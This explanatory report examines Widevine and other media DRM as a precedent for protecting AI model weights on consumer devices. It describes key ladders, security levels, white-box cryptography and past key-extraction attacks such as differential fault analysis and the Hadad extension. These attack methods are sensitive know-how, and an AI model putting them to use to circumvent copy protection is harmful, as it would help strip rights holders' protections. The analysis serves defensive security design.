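# Media DRM such as Widevine as a precedent for protecting AI models on phones and PCs

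## What media DRM protects and why models on devices face the same attacker

Digital rights management (DRM) lets a customer's device open a film, song or book while keeping the customer from copying it. Microsoft, in its *Glossary and Abbreviations*, describes it as encryption that stays on the work, so that anyone who wants to use the work must first get a license. Netflix, Disney+, Amazon Prime Video and Hulu use Widevine, Google's DRM system. *A First Look at Digital Rights Management Systems* (Rafi, Shepherd and Markantonakis, 2023) puts the number of devices with Widevine at 5 billion.

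AI companies now face the same problem as film studios. Some ship models that run entirely on a customer's phone or PC, so the model file is on hardware the company does not control. Studios have been putting valuable files on other people's hardware since the DVD, so there is a long record of what DRM achieved and where it failed.

### How an encrypted film reaches the screen

A streaming service prepares a film once. Packaging software cuts it into short segments, makes versions of each at several resolutions, and encrypts them with content keys. The encrypted segments go to a content delivery network, a set of servers around the world that hold copies close to viewers. The keys go separately to a license server. The delivery network does not have to keep the segments secret, because they are useless without the keys.

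Rafi and colleagues explain that when a viewer presses play, the player fetches a list of the media segments and the data identifying their keys. It passes that data to the content decryption module (CDM), the part of the player that requests licenses, holds keys and decrypts. The CDM creates an encrypted license request, which the player forwards to the license server. The server checks the request and returns an encrypted license. The CDM opens the license, extracts the content key and decrypts the segments for display. With Widevine, the device contacts the license service only through a proxy run by the streaming company. The proxy validates each request and adds the company's own rules. Google makes the finished license specific to the device that requested it.

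Each license works on only one device, but every subscriber can receive the same encrypted file. This keeps streaming costs down, because one stored copy serves millions of people, but it also lets a content key extracted from one device decrypt that file anywhere. A service can limit the damage by using more keys. W3C's *Encrypted Media Extensions* (2026) advises a separate key for each set of streams under a different policy, for example one for each resolution. A service can then give a poorly protected device only the key to the low-resolution version. Rafi and colleagues report, however, that when Chau and colleagues examined 141 Android apps in 2018, they found that Amazon Music used a single key for its whole collection of 40 million songs.

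Two standards let one service reach devices that carry different DRM systems. Common Encryption, an international standard whose current edition is ISO (2023), specifies how to encrypt a file with the AES-128 cipher so that several DRM systems can open the same copy. Each system still has its own way of obtaining keys, storing them and enforcing rules, as ISO (2012) specified in an earlier edition. Encrypted Media Extensions, from the web standards body W3C, gives web pages a common way to find a browser's CDM and exchange license messages with it. Both standards are public and neither is a DRM system, so the secrets are in the DRM systems used with them.

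The three main media DRM systems are Google's Widevine, Microsoft's PlayReady and Apple's FairPlay. Widevine is part of Android and also works in Chrome, Firefox and many smart televisions. PlayReady is part of Windows and also runs on set-top boxes and televisions. FairPlay runs on Apple's devices. The three differ in how much they supply. Google offers packaging software, a license service and a player, while Microsoft provides a kit that streaming companies use to build their own servers. Apple described FairPlay Streaming at a 2015 developer session as "really only a secure key delivery system". Rafi and colleagues found that none of the three covers every function a service needs, so each streaming company must fill the gaps itself, with varying success.

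### The owner as attacker

Ordinary cryptography protects a message between a sender and a receiver from a third party. In DRM, the subscriber who receives the film is also the person who might copy it, and the service has to give that subscriber's device both the encrypted file and the key.

The owner of a device has advantages that a thief on the network lacks. The owner can replace the operating system, attach instruments to the circuit board, disconnect from the internet so that nobody sees the attempt, buy a second device after ruining the first, and take as long as needed. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2006) wrote on his blog, on the page *Entries Tagged "DRM"*, that if Alice controls the device and Bob wants to control secrets inside it, "Bob has a very difficult security problem." He was discussing a paper on a side-channel attack, which works out a secret from the time a computation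 takes, the power it uses or the radiation it emits. Such attacks suit someone who has physical possession of the device.

Manufacturers have responded by building in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated area of the processor that even the device's owner cannot easily access and whose memory the main operating system cannot read. The Android Open Source Project's *Trusty TEE* describes one such environment, in which the main processor is considered untrusted and cannot access certain regions of memory or the write-once fuses where the manufacturer stores device-specific keys. Ordinary software has to delegate any work with those keys to a trusted application, a signed program that runs inside the TEE. The page describes DRM as the best-known use of this arrangement on Android, with the main processor handling only encrypted content.

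All of this depends on a root of trust. One definition in NIST's glossary is "a starting point that is implicitly trusted". In DRM, the term usually means the first secret on the device, which starts a chain of keys, called the key ladder, that ends with the key for a particular film. Anyone who learns the first secret can generally obtain the rest of the keys in the chain. Devices without a usable TEE have to hide their keys in ordinary program code, which protects them much less, so services often send these devices only lower resolutions.

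A TEE limits the device owner's options for attack but doesn't eliminate them. Trusty, like many TEEs, runs on the same processor as Android, and Rafi and colleagues note that sharing a processor and memory has exposed TEEs to side-channel attacks. They rated the risk of such attacks to Widevine as low because the attacks require specialist equipment and skill. But they based that rating on public documentation, without testing devices, and they report that an attacker had already extracted Widevine keys from one manufacturer's TEE. The arithmetic below also shows why the rarity of the required skill offers little reassurance.

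When an attacker does extract a device's secrets, the remedy is to revoke the device, which means that license servers stop giving it keys. According to Microsoft's *What is PlayReady Revocation*, Microsoft adds the compromised client to a list, and companies that run PlayReady servers must update their copies of the list once a week. Recent versions of the server software, however, let an operator ignore individual entries and keep serving a revoked device. Revocation can deny a device keys for films it requests later, but it has no effect on films that someone has already decrypted and copied.

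Media DRM also has legal protection. In the United States, the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 made it illegal to circumvent measures that protect copyrighted works, and Rafi and colleagues count nearly 50 reported federal cases that raised such claims by 2016. The act also discouraged researchers from studying DRM until officials widened the exemptions in 2018. Because researchers had a legal reason to keep quiet and pirates have had little reason to publish their methods, the number of published attacks is a poor guide to how many there have been.

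### Weights on a customer's device

An AI model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, which its developer sets by training. The program that runs the model is short by comparison, and often public. It turns the user's input into numbers and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to produce an answer. Nearly everything the developer paid for is in the weights, and whoever copies them can run the model without paying for the training. A model with 3 billion weights, stored at four bits each, is also small enough to copy easily, since it takes up 1.5 gigabytes, about as much as a compressed film.

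A company can avoid the problem by keeping the weights on its own servers and sending customers only the answers, as companies generally do with their largest proprietary models. There are several reasons to ship a smaller one anyway. A model on the phone answers without waiting for a network. It can work on messages, photographs or speech that never leave the device, and it works on an aeroplane. It also runs on a processor and a battery that the customer has paid for, which matters to a company with hundreds of millions of users. (Developers who publish their weights for anyone to download have no secret of this kind to keep.)

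The streaming arrangement suits AI models fairly well. A developer could encrypt the weights, send them through a delivery network, release the key only to approved devices, and have a protected component decrypt and run them. Protection of the models now on phones and PCs varies widely, as a later section describes. Whatever protection a developer chooses, the attacker is the same one film studios face, a customer who holds the device and can work on it undisturbed. The processor must also eventually have the weights in a form it can compute with, just as the screen must eventually have a picture it can display.

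*The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, written in the early 2000s by Biddle, England and two colleagues at Microsoft, describes tying a program to one machine as easier than protecting passive content, such as a song. The program only has to resist tampering, whereas content protection must also hide and manage secrets. Model weights are data that another program reads, so protecting them is like protecting the song. According to the paper, even the easier task had gone badly, because people had broken every software copy protection then in use.

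### Why one breach may be enough

Suppose that N devices hold the same file, and that each leaks it with probability p, independently of the others. A given device keeps the secret with probability 1 − p. All of them keep it with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one leak is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

Suppose the chance p of a leak from any one device is one in a million, which would be excellent security for a consumer product. The chance of at least one leak is then about 9.5% with 100,000 devices, 63% with a million, and 99.995% with 10 million. To keep that chance under 1% with 10 million devices, the maker would have to reduce p to about one in a billion.

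The formula shows why defense becomes much harder at scale, but its assumption of independence is false in two important ways.

Only a few people have a good chance of getting a key out of a phone, and nearly all other phone owners have none. The number to put in the formula is therefore closer to the number of capable people who care to try than to the number of phones sold. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 such people each have a 5% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 64%, and with 100 people it is over 99%. A popular film attracts many capable people. It is much harder to say how many a given model would attract, which would depend on how good it was compared with the models anyone can download for free.

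Phones of one model also share the same chip and firmware, so a method that opens one will often open them all. Biddle and colleagues called this "break once, break everywhere" and judged most commercial DRM of their time vulnerable to it. Their example was the scheme on DVDs, where the method for defeating it spread across websites and even T-shirts. If all the risk comes from a shared flaw, the chance of a leak is the chance that somebody finds that flaw, and selling more devices does not in itself raise it. But once somebody finds the flaw, every device that shares it is exposed, and revocation is harmful because cutting off the compromised device model also cuts off all its honest owners.

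Resistance to attacks that work on many devices helps a streaming service more than it helps a developer whose model has identical weights on every phone. The service has new films to protect every week, but an attacker who extracts the weights from one phone has the whole model, even if the method works on no other phone.

Whether that matters depends on how easily the copy spreads. In *Microsoft Research DRM talk* (2004), Cory Doctorow, a critic of DRM addressing Microsoft's own researchers, rejected the idea that protection need only stop the average person. He argued that the average person does not have to break anything, only to search for a copy that someone more skilled has extracted. Biddle and colleagues agreed about the mechanism but argued that the result depends on the network. Even sophisticated DRM would be useless if copies reached everyone instantly, while even weak DRM would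 work very well if people shared only within small, isolated groups. They limited the argument to things sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous users and treated industrial secrets as a different problem. A proprietary model on phones fits both categories, because it is an industrial secret that its owner distributes to a mass market.

Counting broken systems would therefore be a poor way to measure what DRM achieved. Biddle and colleagues judged that DVDs succeeded beyond the industry's wildest expectations even though their copy protection was broken. They estimated that existing DRM typically held for months to years, but that figure is hard to trust because much of the protected content was of little interest to anyone. They also expected corporate customers to stay mostly within the law, whatever copies were in circulation. Each case should be judged by what the DRM delayed,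 limited or prevented, and for whom. A studio that earns most of its money from a film in the first few months may be content with a delay, but a developer that wants to keep its weights from a competitor may need them to stay secret for as long as the model is worth copying.

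## Widevine's hardware tier: how a phone decrypts a film without exposing the key

A small Seattle company, Internet Direct Media, created Widevine in 1999 and later renamed itself after the product. Google bought the company in 2010.

Google now supplies Widevine free to makers of Android devices. Widevine's *Overview of Technology* puts the volume at 82 billion licenses a quarter, or about 10,000 a second. Google keeps most of the inner workings secret. *Widevine*, the front page of Google's documentation, says that what a reader can see depends on having a Widevine license and on the level of access Google has granted.

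*Exploring Widevine for Fun and Profit* (Patat, Sabt and Fouque, 2022) gives a much fuller public account than the company's own. The researchers reconstructed the protocol by reverse-engineering the software on four Google phones released between 2013 and 2018. Their work was easier because the trusted application that does Widevine's most sensitive work was not obfuscated and still contained readable debugging messages. All four phones used Qualcomm's TEE, so the way they store keys may not be typical of other chips. But the researchers also found that Widevine's messages on Android are very similar to those in desktop browsers, which suggests that the protocol works in much the same way on both.

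### What L1, L2 and L3 mean

A player has to decrypt a film and then decode it, turning the compressed data into pictures. Widevine's three security levels differ in where each step happens. An L1 device does both inside the TEE. An L2 device decrypts inside the TEE but, as Rafi and colleagues describe, returns the decrypted film to a decoder outside it. An L3 device does both in ordinary software.

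L2 protects the key much better than it protects the film. Software that can read the decoder's input gets an exact copy of the compressed film without needing the key. L2 is rare. Patat and colleagues report that Widevine does not offer it on Android, and Android Authority describes Android and ChromeOS devices as either L1 or L3.

On an L1 phone, the Widevine library that runs in ordinary Android mostly passes requests to the trusted application in the TEE, which holds the keys and does the cryptography. On an L3 phone, the same library contains the whole CDM, in code that Google has deliberately made hard to read. According to Rafi and colleagues, Google writes the decryption module for L3, while the chip's manufacturer writes the one for L1. L1's security therefore depends on many companies, and a mistake by one chip maker can expose the phones that use its chips without affecting other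 phones.

The level also depends on how the device starts up. With secure boot, each piece of software checks the signature on the next before running it, so an altered system should fail to load. Widevine requires signed system software at every level. For L1 and L2, the checks must also cover Widevine's components in the TEE, and for L1 they must cover the components that handle the decrypted video. A phone can lose its level after tampering. Patat and colleagues mention phones that Widevine has locked out of the TEE for this reason, leaving them with only software protection. An owner who replaces the operating system to get at a film may therefore no longer receive the best version of it.

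Android Developers' *MediaDrm*, the reference for the DRM interface that Android apps use, defines five levels of robustness, and TPStreams' *Widevine Specs* matches them to Widevine's three security levels.

| Android's name for the level | What it protects, and where | Widevine level |
|---|---|---|
| SW_SECURE_CRYPTO | Keys, in software | L3 |
| SW_SECURE_DECODE | Keys and decoding, in software | L3 |
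| HW_SECURE_CRYPTO | Keys and decryption, in the TEE | L2 |
| HW_SECURE_DECODE | Keys, decryption and decoding, in the TEE | L1 |
| HW_SECURE_ALL | All of these, plus all handling of the video before and after decoding, in the TEE | L1 |

The software levels use white-box cryptography, which is code written to hide a key even from someone who can watch the code run. The two highest levels both count as L1, but only HW_SECURE_ALL protects the pictures after decoding, so a service that wants protection all the way to the screen has to request that level specifically.

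### The keybox

The key ladder on an Android phone starts with the keybox, a record of 128 bytes that the manufacturer normally installs in the factory. Patat and colleagues identified its five fields:

- a device ID of 32 bytes, different for every device
- a device key of 16 bytes, for the AES cipher
- a provisioning token of 72 bytes, which the phone uses when it asks Google for further credentials
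- a marker of 4 bytes, which identifies the record as a keybox
- a checksum of 4 bytes

The device key is the root of trust. The checksum detects accidental damage but does little against deliberate changes, since anyone can recalculate it.

A factory has to get this secret into the chip without leaving copies behind. For Chromebooks, a factory script from ChromiumOS (2021) reads the keybox from the factory's data, verifies the checksum, encrypts the keybox for transport and passes it to the trusted application, which returns an encrypted version for storage. Rafi and colleagues say this encryption uses a key unique to the device. Only that phone's secure hardware can decrypt the stored keybox, so copying it out of the phone's memory is of little use.

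### Provisioning

The phone uses the device key to obtain another key, not to open films directly. This step, called provisioning, usually happens once.

The CDM generates a nonce, a random number that it will accept only once. It then derives working keys from the device key and uses one to attach an authentication code to its request. This code is a kind of checksum that nobody can calculate without the key, so the provisioning server can tell that the request came from a real device and that nobody altered it on the way. The server replies with a certificate and a 2048-bit RSA private key encrypted for that device.

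RSA keys come in pairs. Anyone with the public key can encrypt messages that only the private key can decrypt, and can check signatures made with the private key. When the provisioning server's reply arrives, the content decryption module (CDM) checks the nonce and the authentication code, decrypts the RSA private key in the reply, and encrypts it again with a key that exists only on that device. The phone can then keep the encrypted private key in ordinary storage. If the owner deletes or damages the file, the phone goes through provisioning again.

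This extra key has several advantages. The phone rarely uses its root of trust, so an attacker has fewer chances to observe it. The RSA key can be replaced over the network, whereas the keybox is normally installed at the factory. License servers can also recognize a device from its certificate, without a list of secret device keys. Google's *Overview* explains that streaming companies may run their own license service with software from Google. If those companies needed every phone's device key, a break-in at any one of them could expose the whole system.

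However, replacing the RSA key does not secure a phone whose device key has leaked. The new RSA key is protected by the device key when it is sent to the phone, so anyone who has the device key can decrypt it too.

Not all manufacturers follow this pattern. The security firm Neodyme describes a simpler model, in which the device uses the token from its keybox to request licenses directly, and another in which the manufacturer handles the certificates itself.

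Elsewhere in Android, Google has been moving away from secrets installed in the factory. Attestation, which lets a phone prove to a server what hardware and software it has, used to depend on private keys installed there. In *Upgrading Android Attestation*, Bires (2022) announced that from Android 12 the factory could instead read out a public key from each device, and the device would receive its certificates over the network. A public key is useless to a thief, so this removes one place where the secret could leak. Bires also wanted to make it easier to restore trust in devices after someone finds a vulnerability.

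Widevine does not appear to have made the same change. Its product page still describes factory-provisioned keyboxes as the way to establish a hardware root of trust, and Android's current reference still lists the same five robustness levels. Google's public documentation shows no change to either in 2025 or 2026. This is weak evidence, though, because Google could change provisioning details in documents that only its licensees can read.

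### From the license to the content key

When the viewer presses play, the CDM creates a license request containing a new nonce and a description of the device, and signs it with the RSA private key. The signature stops someone from inventing a device or altering a real device's request. Patat and colleagues object that the identifiers in such descriptions let outside servers recognize a device and profile what its owner watches without the owner's consent. But a license server needs some way to recognize a compromised device in order to refuse it keys.

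The license contains a session key encrypted with the device's RSA key, which ties the license to that device. Someone who later extracts the RSA private key can therefore open licenses they saved earlier, as well as new ones.

The CDM never uses the session key itself to decrypt anything else in the license. It derives three keys from it: a 128-bit key that decrypts the content keys, a 256-bit key that authenticates messages from the device, and a 256-bit key that authenticates messages from the server. Together they need 640 bits. The derivation uses AES-CMAC, a function that takes a key and a message and produces 128 bits, so the CDM has to run it five times. If K is the session key and ‖ means joining pieces of data end to end, the calculation is

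encryption key = CMAC(K, 1 ‖ encryption label ‖ device data)

authentication keys = CMAC(K, i ‖ authentication label ‖ device data), for i = 1, 2, 3, 4.

The first two authentication results form one 256-bit key, and the other two form the second. The CDM derives its working keys for provisioning the same way, but uses the device key instead of K.

Because the labels and counters differ, each run gives an unrelated result, and someone who learned one derived key could not use it to compute the session key or the other derived keys. Using a separate authentication key for each direction stops an attacker from sending one of the device's own messages back to it as though it came from the server.

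The CDM now checks that nobody has altered the license and decrypts the content keys. Each is a 128-bit AES key with its own 128-bit key control block, which contains a marker, a nonce, a lifetime and a set of usage bits. The usage bits specify what the device may do with the key and help to prevent rollback, in which an owner reinstalls an older version of the software to exploit a known flaw. The server can encrypt each block with the content key it belongs to, which makes it harder to attach one key's looser terms to another key. The CDM rejects any content key whose control block fails the check.

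The nonce prevents replay. Suppose a viewer rents a film for 48 hours and saves the license. Without a nonce, the viewer could load the same license again next week and watch the film without paying again. The CDM prevents this by accepting the license only if it contains a number that the CDM recently generated, and by deleting that number after loading the keys.

Patat and colleagues found that the CDM generates at most 20 nonces a second and keeps up to 16 waiting. They do not explain the rate limit, but a likely reason is that each nonce has only 32 bits, or about 4.3 billion possible values. An attacker requesting nonces at that rate would need about seven years on average to get an old one again. Without the limit, a fast processor might need only hours.

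Some licenses need renewal during playback. A renewal can extend a content key's lifetime but cannot change the key or what the device may do with it. Android's developer documentation recommends using renewals to limit how many devices on one account play films at the same time. The service issues short licenses and refuses to renew them on devices over the limit. Google has deprecated a separate Android mechanism for this, called secure stops, in which the device gave the server evidence that it had stopped using a key.

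### The secure video path

The key ladder protects the content key, but the phone still has to decrypt the film to play it. The secure video path keeps the film in protected memory from decryption to display.

The streaming app downloads the encrypted segments, tells Android which DRM session they belong to, and passes them to the decoder. According to Android Developers, the segments stay encrypted until they reach the decoder. On an L1 phone, the TEE then decrypts them into an area of memory that ordinary software cannot read. The decoder reads from that area and writes the finished pictures to protected memory too, where the display hardware picks them up. The app never holds a decrypted frame, so an owner who takes complete control of the app, or even of Android, should still be unable to save the film. For the same reason, a screenshot of a protected film usually shows a black rectangle.

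Chromium's source code has a similar arrangement for ChromeOS. A program that asks Widevine to decrypt a piece of film can supply a secure buffer for the result. If it doesn't, Widevine returns the decrypted data in ordinary memory, but only if the DRM policy allows it.

Protection matters most between decryption and decoding, when the film is still compressed, because someone who captured the data then would have a file of a few gigabytes, identical to the one the studio supplied. An uncompressed frame of 1080p video typically takes up about 3.1 megabytes, so decoding a two-hour film at 24 frames a second produces more than 500 gigabytes. Someone who captured those frames would have to compress them again and lose some quality.

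All this depends on hardware that some devices lack. The Android Open Source Project's *DRM* page says a device should have features including secure boot, a trusted output, and protection for keys and decrypted frames, but that not every hardware platform supports them all.

Protected memory secures the film only inside the phone. If the viewer connects a television by cable, High-bandwidth Digital Content Protection (HDCP), a scheme developed by Intel, encrypts the signal between the two. A recorder plugged in between them should get nothing usable, though HDCP can't stop someone from filming the screen with a camera. HDCP has its own keys, separate from the key ladder, because the phone has already decrypted and decoded the film. A license can specify which version of HDCP the output must have. Android's interface reports the highest version the device supports and the version it has negotiated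 with the connected screen, from 1.0 to 2.3. It treats a device with no digital output as secure, since there is no cable to protect.

The secure video path is also the part of Widevine that an AI developer would find hardest to reuse. According to Android Developers, Android's DRM system already lets a company deliver keys to a device using its factory-installed root of trust, and an app can then use those keys to decrypt arbitrary data. A developer could send encrypted weights to a phone this way. But Patat and colleagues found that this function returns the decrypted data to the app without any particular protection. The decryption key would stay in the TEE, but the weights would be in ordinary memory, where the phone's owner could copy them. L2 has the same weakness, but it would be worse here because the owner could copy the whole model and use it without further work. Widevine's protected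 path leads to a video decoder, so protecting weights as well as L1 protects films would require a similar path to the processor that runs the model.

### Why the best picture goes only to L1

The restriction of high resolution to L1 is a business rule, which the streaming company applies when it decides which keys to put in a license. The cryptography doesn't require it, and an L3 device could decrypt a 4K film if it had the key.

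The rule depends on each resolution having its own key, as W3C advises. Axinom, which runs a key service for streaming companies, lets them request separate keys for audio, standard definition, high definition and two grades of ultra-high definition. The company's proxy selects the keys a device may have based on the device's level and the customer's subscription. Intertrust's *Google Widevine DRM* reports that rights owners, such as film studios, usually insist on L1 support and separate keys for audio and video before they allow a service to offer premium content.

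Widevine Classic, an older version of the system, distinguished L1 from L3 devices in the status they reported. Google's *How to determine if Android device is security Level 1* shows that an L1 device provisioned in the factory reported that it was provisioned, while an L3 device provisioned later reported that it was provisioned for standard definition only. Patat and colleagues describe a similar limit in the current system, which allows high definition only on L1 and a lower resolution on L3.

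Services have a reason to keep serving L3 devices, since requiring L1 for every version of a film would turn away paying customers with old phones and ordinary laptops. Bitmovin's *Widevine Security Levels in Depth*, written for developers who use the company's video player, explains that high-resolution versions use higher robustness levels than standard-definition ones, and warns that playback fails if the developer requests a level the device does not support. Offering versions at different levels lets a service keep those customers and limit what it loses if one of them extracts a key. An AI developer could similarly send a large model only to devices with good hardware protection and a smaller one to the rest.

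### One film on two devices

Suppose a service encrypts a film's audio, standard-definition (SD) video and high-definition (HD) video with three different keys, and releases the HD key only to L1 devices. A subscriber starts the film on an L1 phone and later continues in Chrome on a laptop. Desktop browsers support only L3, according to TPStreams.

The laptop's owner can download the encrypted HD file, but the license server will not send the laptop a key to decrypt it.

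The key ladder on the laptop is also shorter. Patat and colleagues found that Widevine in a desktop browser starts from an RSA private key, which white-box cryptography hides in the CDM's code, rather than from a keybox. The laptop then receives a session key and derives working keys from it, as the phone does.

| Key | L1 phone | L3 laptop | What someone who learned the key could open |
|---|---|---|---|
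| Device key | In the factory keybox, usable only in the TEE | None | Any RSA key sent to that phone, and so all the keys below it |
| RSA private key | Obtained by provisioning, usable only in the TEE | Hidden in the browser's CDM | Licenses encrypted to that key, including old ones the person has saved |
| Session key | Decrypted in the TEE | Decrypted in software | One license |
| Content keys | Audio, SD and HD | Audio and SD | Those versions of the film, wherever anyone has the encrypted file |

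The subscriber sees a sharper picture on the phone. An attacker who took full control of the laptop could copy the film in standard definition, but the HD version would remain encrypted because its key was never on the laptop. Researchers have recovered L3 keys several times, as the next section describes.

The license server must distinguish L1 devices from L3 devices to keep HD keys from the latter. Widevine uses separate root keys for L1 and L3, so an L3 device should not be able to get HD keys just by reporting a higher level. But a program that had an L1 phone's keybox could pass as that phone, and one researcher reported in 2021 that he had extracted the keybox from a Google Pixel 4.

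## Widevine's software tier and the repeated recovery of its keys

Widevine needs L3 for desktop browsers and old phones. Threatpost's *Researchers Compromise Netflix Content in Widevine DRM Hack* reports that L3 is also needed for cheap devices without a TEE, which are common in countries such as China. A phone maker chooses the chip and controls how the phone starts up. Google has no such control over a laptop, where the owner may be running a debugger alongside Chrome.

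On these machines, the CDM can protect its keys only by being hard to understand. It combines obfuscation, which rearranges a program so that it still works but is hard for a person to follow, with white-box cryptography, which aims to hide the key itself. In Widevine's Android library, Patat and colleagues found a common form of obfuscation called control-flow flattening, which breaks up the natural order of a program's steps so that a reader cannot easily tell which comes next.

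### How a program can use a key without storing it

*Unboxing the White-Box*, a 2015 paper from the Black Hat security conference, describes the idea as merging the key and the cipher into a new program from which the key is hard to extract.

One step of a cipher such as AES takes a byte of data, x, combines it with a byte of the key, k, and looks up the result in a public table, S. An ordinary program stores k and works out S(x ⊕ k), where ⊕ compares two bytes bit by bit. A white-box designer works out the answer for all 256 possible values of x in advance, and ships only the finished table:

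T(x) = S(x ⊕ k), for x = 0, 1, …, 255.

The program can now do this step without k appearing anywhere in it. But the table on its own hides very little. T(0) is equal to S(k), and S is public, so anyone can look for the value T(0) in S and read off k from its position. The designer therefore scrambles the output of each table with a secret rearrangement, g, and makes the next table begin by undoing it:

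T′(x) = g(S(x ⊕ k)).

The scrambling cancels out over the whole calculation, so the program still gives the right answer, but each table looks random on its own. An AES-128 key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. The designer hopes that working out the key from the tables will be almost as hard as trying them all.

### Why the key tends to come out

Cryptographers usually judge a cipher against an attacker who sees only its inputs and outputs, but a laptop's owner can also see every step in between. The owner can run the CDM on the same data any number of times, stop it at any point, read its memory, change a value and let it continue. The CDM also can't rely on a secret kept elsewhere, so everything it needs for decryption must be in the program or in the messages it receives. Obfuscation can make the key hard to find but can't remove it from the program.

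An attacker may not need the key, because an attacker who copies the whole white-box program can use it to decrypt content without understanding how it works. Designers try to prevent this by making the program check which computer it is on, but the check also runs on the attacker's computer, where the attacker can study it.

Differential fault analysis exploits the owner's ability to disturb a calculation. The attacker runs the cipher once normally, then again on the same data with a small error introduced near the end, and compares the two outputs. AES is public, so the attacker knows how an error at that point should spread, and only some values of the key could have produced the difference between the outputs. Each further error rules out more values until only one remains. Engineers first used this method against smart cards, where causing the right error takes laboratory equipment,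 but in software the attacker only has to change the running program. The attacker also doesn't have to understand the scrambled tables, which wastes much of the designer's effort.

*Unboxing The White Box* (Sanfelix, 2015), the slides for the same Black Hat work, reports results for attacks on five white-box programs. The attacks recovered the keys from four of them after 40 to 90 errors. The fifth attack failed because an extra encoding scrambled the program's final output, leaving the attacker nothing useful to compare. That defense is hard to use in a video player, which has to produce the real film on the attacker's own computer. The five programs were academic designs and public challenges, so the numbers are a poor guide to how long a commercial product would last.

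People have also publicly broken stronger designs. According to the encyclopedia article *White box cryptography*, the 2017 WhibOx contest invited academic and commercial designers to submit programs with a hidden AES key. People broke all 94 entries during the contest, and the best one lasted 28 days. Entrants had to submit their source code, which a company would not do, so a commercial program might take longer to break. Even so, a white-box program is probably most useful to a company that can keep replacing it.

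### Copying the film without the key

In 2016, David Livshits of Ben-Gurion University and Alexandra Mikityuk of Telekom Innovation Laboratories in Berlin found a way around L3 that required no key. Chrome's CDM decrypted the film and passed it to the player, and they could copy it between the two. Ben-Gurion University's *A Bug in Chrome Makes It Easy to Pirate Movies*, a copy of a WIRED report, says they built a working program and filmed it in use. They withheld the details to give Google at least 90 days to respond. The evidence is fairly good, because they demonstrated the program and Google did not dispute it, but outsiders could not check the method. The researchers could not tell whether pirates were already using it.

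The researchers told Google about the issue on 24 May. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why pirates can easily steal movies from Chrome* reported in late June that Google had not yet changed anything. Google's spokesman said the company was examining the issue, but that the issue was not specific to Chrome. Chrome is built on Chromium, whose source code is public, so even if Google changed Chrome, anyone could make a browser that handled decrypted video differently. The researchers found this response baffling, since studios and users were relying on the browser that Google distributed.

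Both sides had a point, because a patch would have stopped people using unmodified Chrome but not someone willing to build a modified browser. Widevine's Verified Media Path now partly addresses this by letting a service refuse licenses to browsers that fail a check on their components, though it doesn't cover browsers on Linux. The researchers thought Google could easily patch that flaw, but that protecting against future ones would require running the CDM in a TEE, which would amount to replacing L3 with hardware protection.

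This is the L3 break that matters most for AI models, because decrypted weights in ordinary memory would be exposed in the same way.

### Buchanan's claim and Hadad's release

In January 2019 the security researcher David Buchanan announced in a tweet that he had broken L3. He wrote that its white-box version of AES-128 was vulnerable to differential fault analysis, and that he could use the recovered key to decrypt streams with an ordinary free video program. He said it took "a few evenings of work". Android Police reported the break as a fact in *Google's Widevine L3 DRM, used by Netflix, Hulu, and HBO, has been* (2019), but Buchanan had published neither code nor a description of his method. Three years later, Patat and colleagues knew of no information about the attack beyond the tweet.

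Later work makes Buchanan's claim more credible. In 2019 the security firm Fidus said it had used a variant of the attack to download *Stranger Things* from Netflix and remove the protection completely, but it also withheld its method. A published attack from 2025, described below, is better evidence. It used the same technique on a 2018 Android version of L3, so Google was shipping white-box AES with this weakness around the time of the tweet, even if this was not the program Buchanan attacked.

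Google acknowledged Buchanan's finding and, according to KrebsOnSecurity's *Google Mending Another Crack in Widevine* (2020), fixed it. According to Patat and colleagues, Buchanan and the next researcher, Tomer Hadad, gave conflicting descriptions of Chrome's root of trust, with Buchanan describing white-box AES and Hadad white-box RSA. Neodyme's *Diving into the depths of Widevine L3* says instead that Hadad broke an updated version that used RSA. If so, the descriptions don't conflict, and Google's replacement lasted less than two years.

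In October 2020, Hadad published a Chrome extension for Windows that anyone could try. It recovered the content keys of films as they played, using an RSA key pair that Hadad had extracted from white-box code made by Arxan, a company that sells software protection. All Windows installations of Chrome used the same key pair, so people who installed the extension did not have to attack their own copy of Chrome or know anything about cryptography.

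Hadad told KrebsOnSecurity that he wanted to show that obfuscation and white-box cryptography would always be defeated eventually. Google called his extension a circumvention, said it affected only L3, and promised to update Widevine with "the latest advancements in code protection". Hadad objected that this was "an inevitable flaw because of the use of software", not an ordinary bug.

Hadad was right if L3 is meant to keep a key secret indefinitely, but Google's answer makes more sense if L3 is meant to keep each key secret for a while and replace it when it leaks. In that case, what matters most is how long each version's key stays secret and how quickly Google releases the next version.

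In this case the replacement was slow. According to *Widevine L3 Decryptor*, Hadad's page for the project, the extension stopped working on 31 May 2021, about seven months after its release. Shipping a new key in new copies of Chrome would not have been enough, because anyone with the old key could have kept requesting licenses. License servers also had to refuse the old key, which meant refusing every browser that still depended on it, so Google may have been waiting for people to update.

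In July 2024, Axinom told streaming companies in its *DRM Announcements* that Google was replacing the CDM in all desktop browsers to address security issues. Chrome users would start to receive the new version on 14 August, it would be available to all of them by 20 August, and other Chromium-based browsers would follow from 3 September. Google would then retire the old CDM, and viewers who had not updated would no longer get licenses. Axinom expected most people to notice nothing, because most browsers update themselves.

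### The Android root of trust

In 2021 Patat and colleagues recovered the entire L3 keybox, including the device key, from a Nexus 5, a 2013 Google phone that still ran many streaming apps. The keybox is the root of trust for both L3 and L1 on Android, whereas L3 in desktop browsers does not start from one.

The researchers did this without breaking the obfuscation. They had already learned how Widevine works from the unprotected program in the hardware tier, so they knew which operations would need the keybox. They then found that the protected code left a readable copy of the keybox in memory when those operations finished, so they didn't need to follow the obfuscated calculation, which would have been very hard. A team with a much better white-box design could also have left its key in memory.

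This is the best documented of the L3 breaks. The researchers published their method, and Google treated their report as top priority, issued a patch and listed the flaw as CVE-2021-0639 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities. The researchers gave the keys they extracted to Google and the other companies concerned so that they could be revoked. However, they tested only one L3 phone, and say that L3 varies from device to device.

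A patch also reaches only phones that still receive updates, and the Nexus 5 was eight years old. All L3 devices receive the same content keys for a film, so Patat and colleagues judged the whole tier to be only as secure as its weakest version. An attacker can choose to watch on an old phone, and researchers have recovered films that way, as a later section describes.

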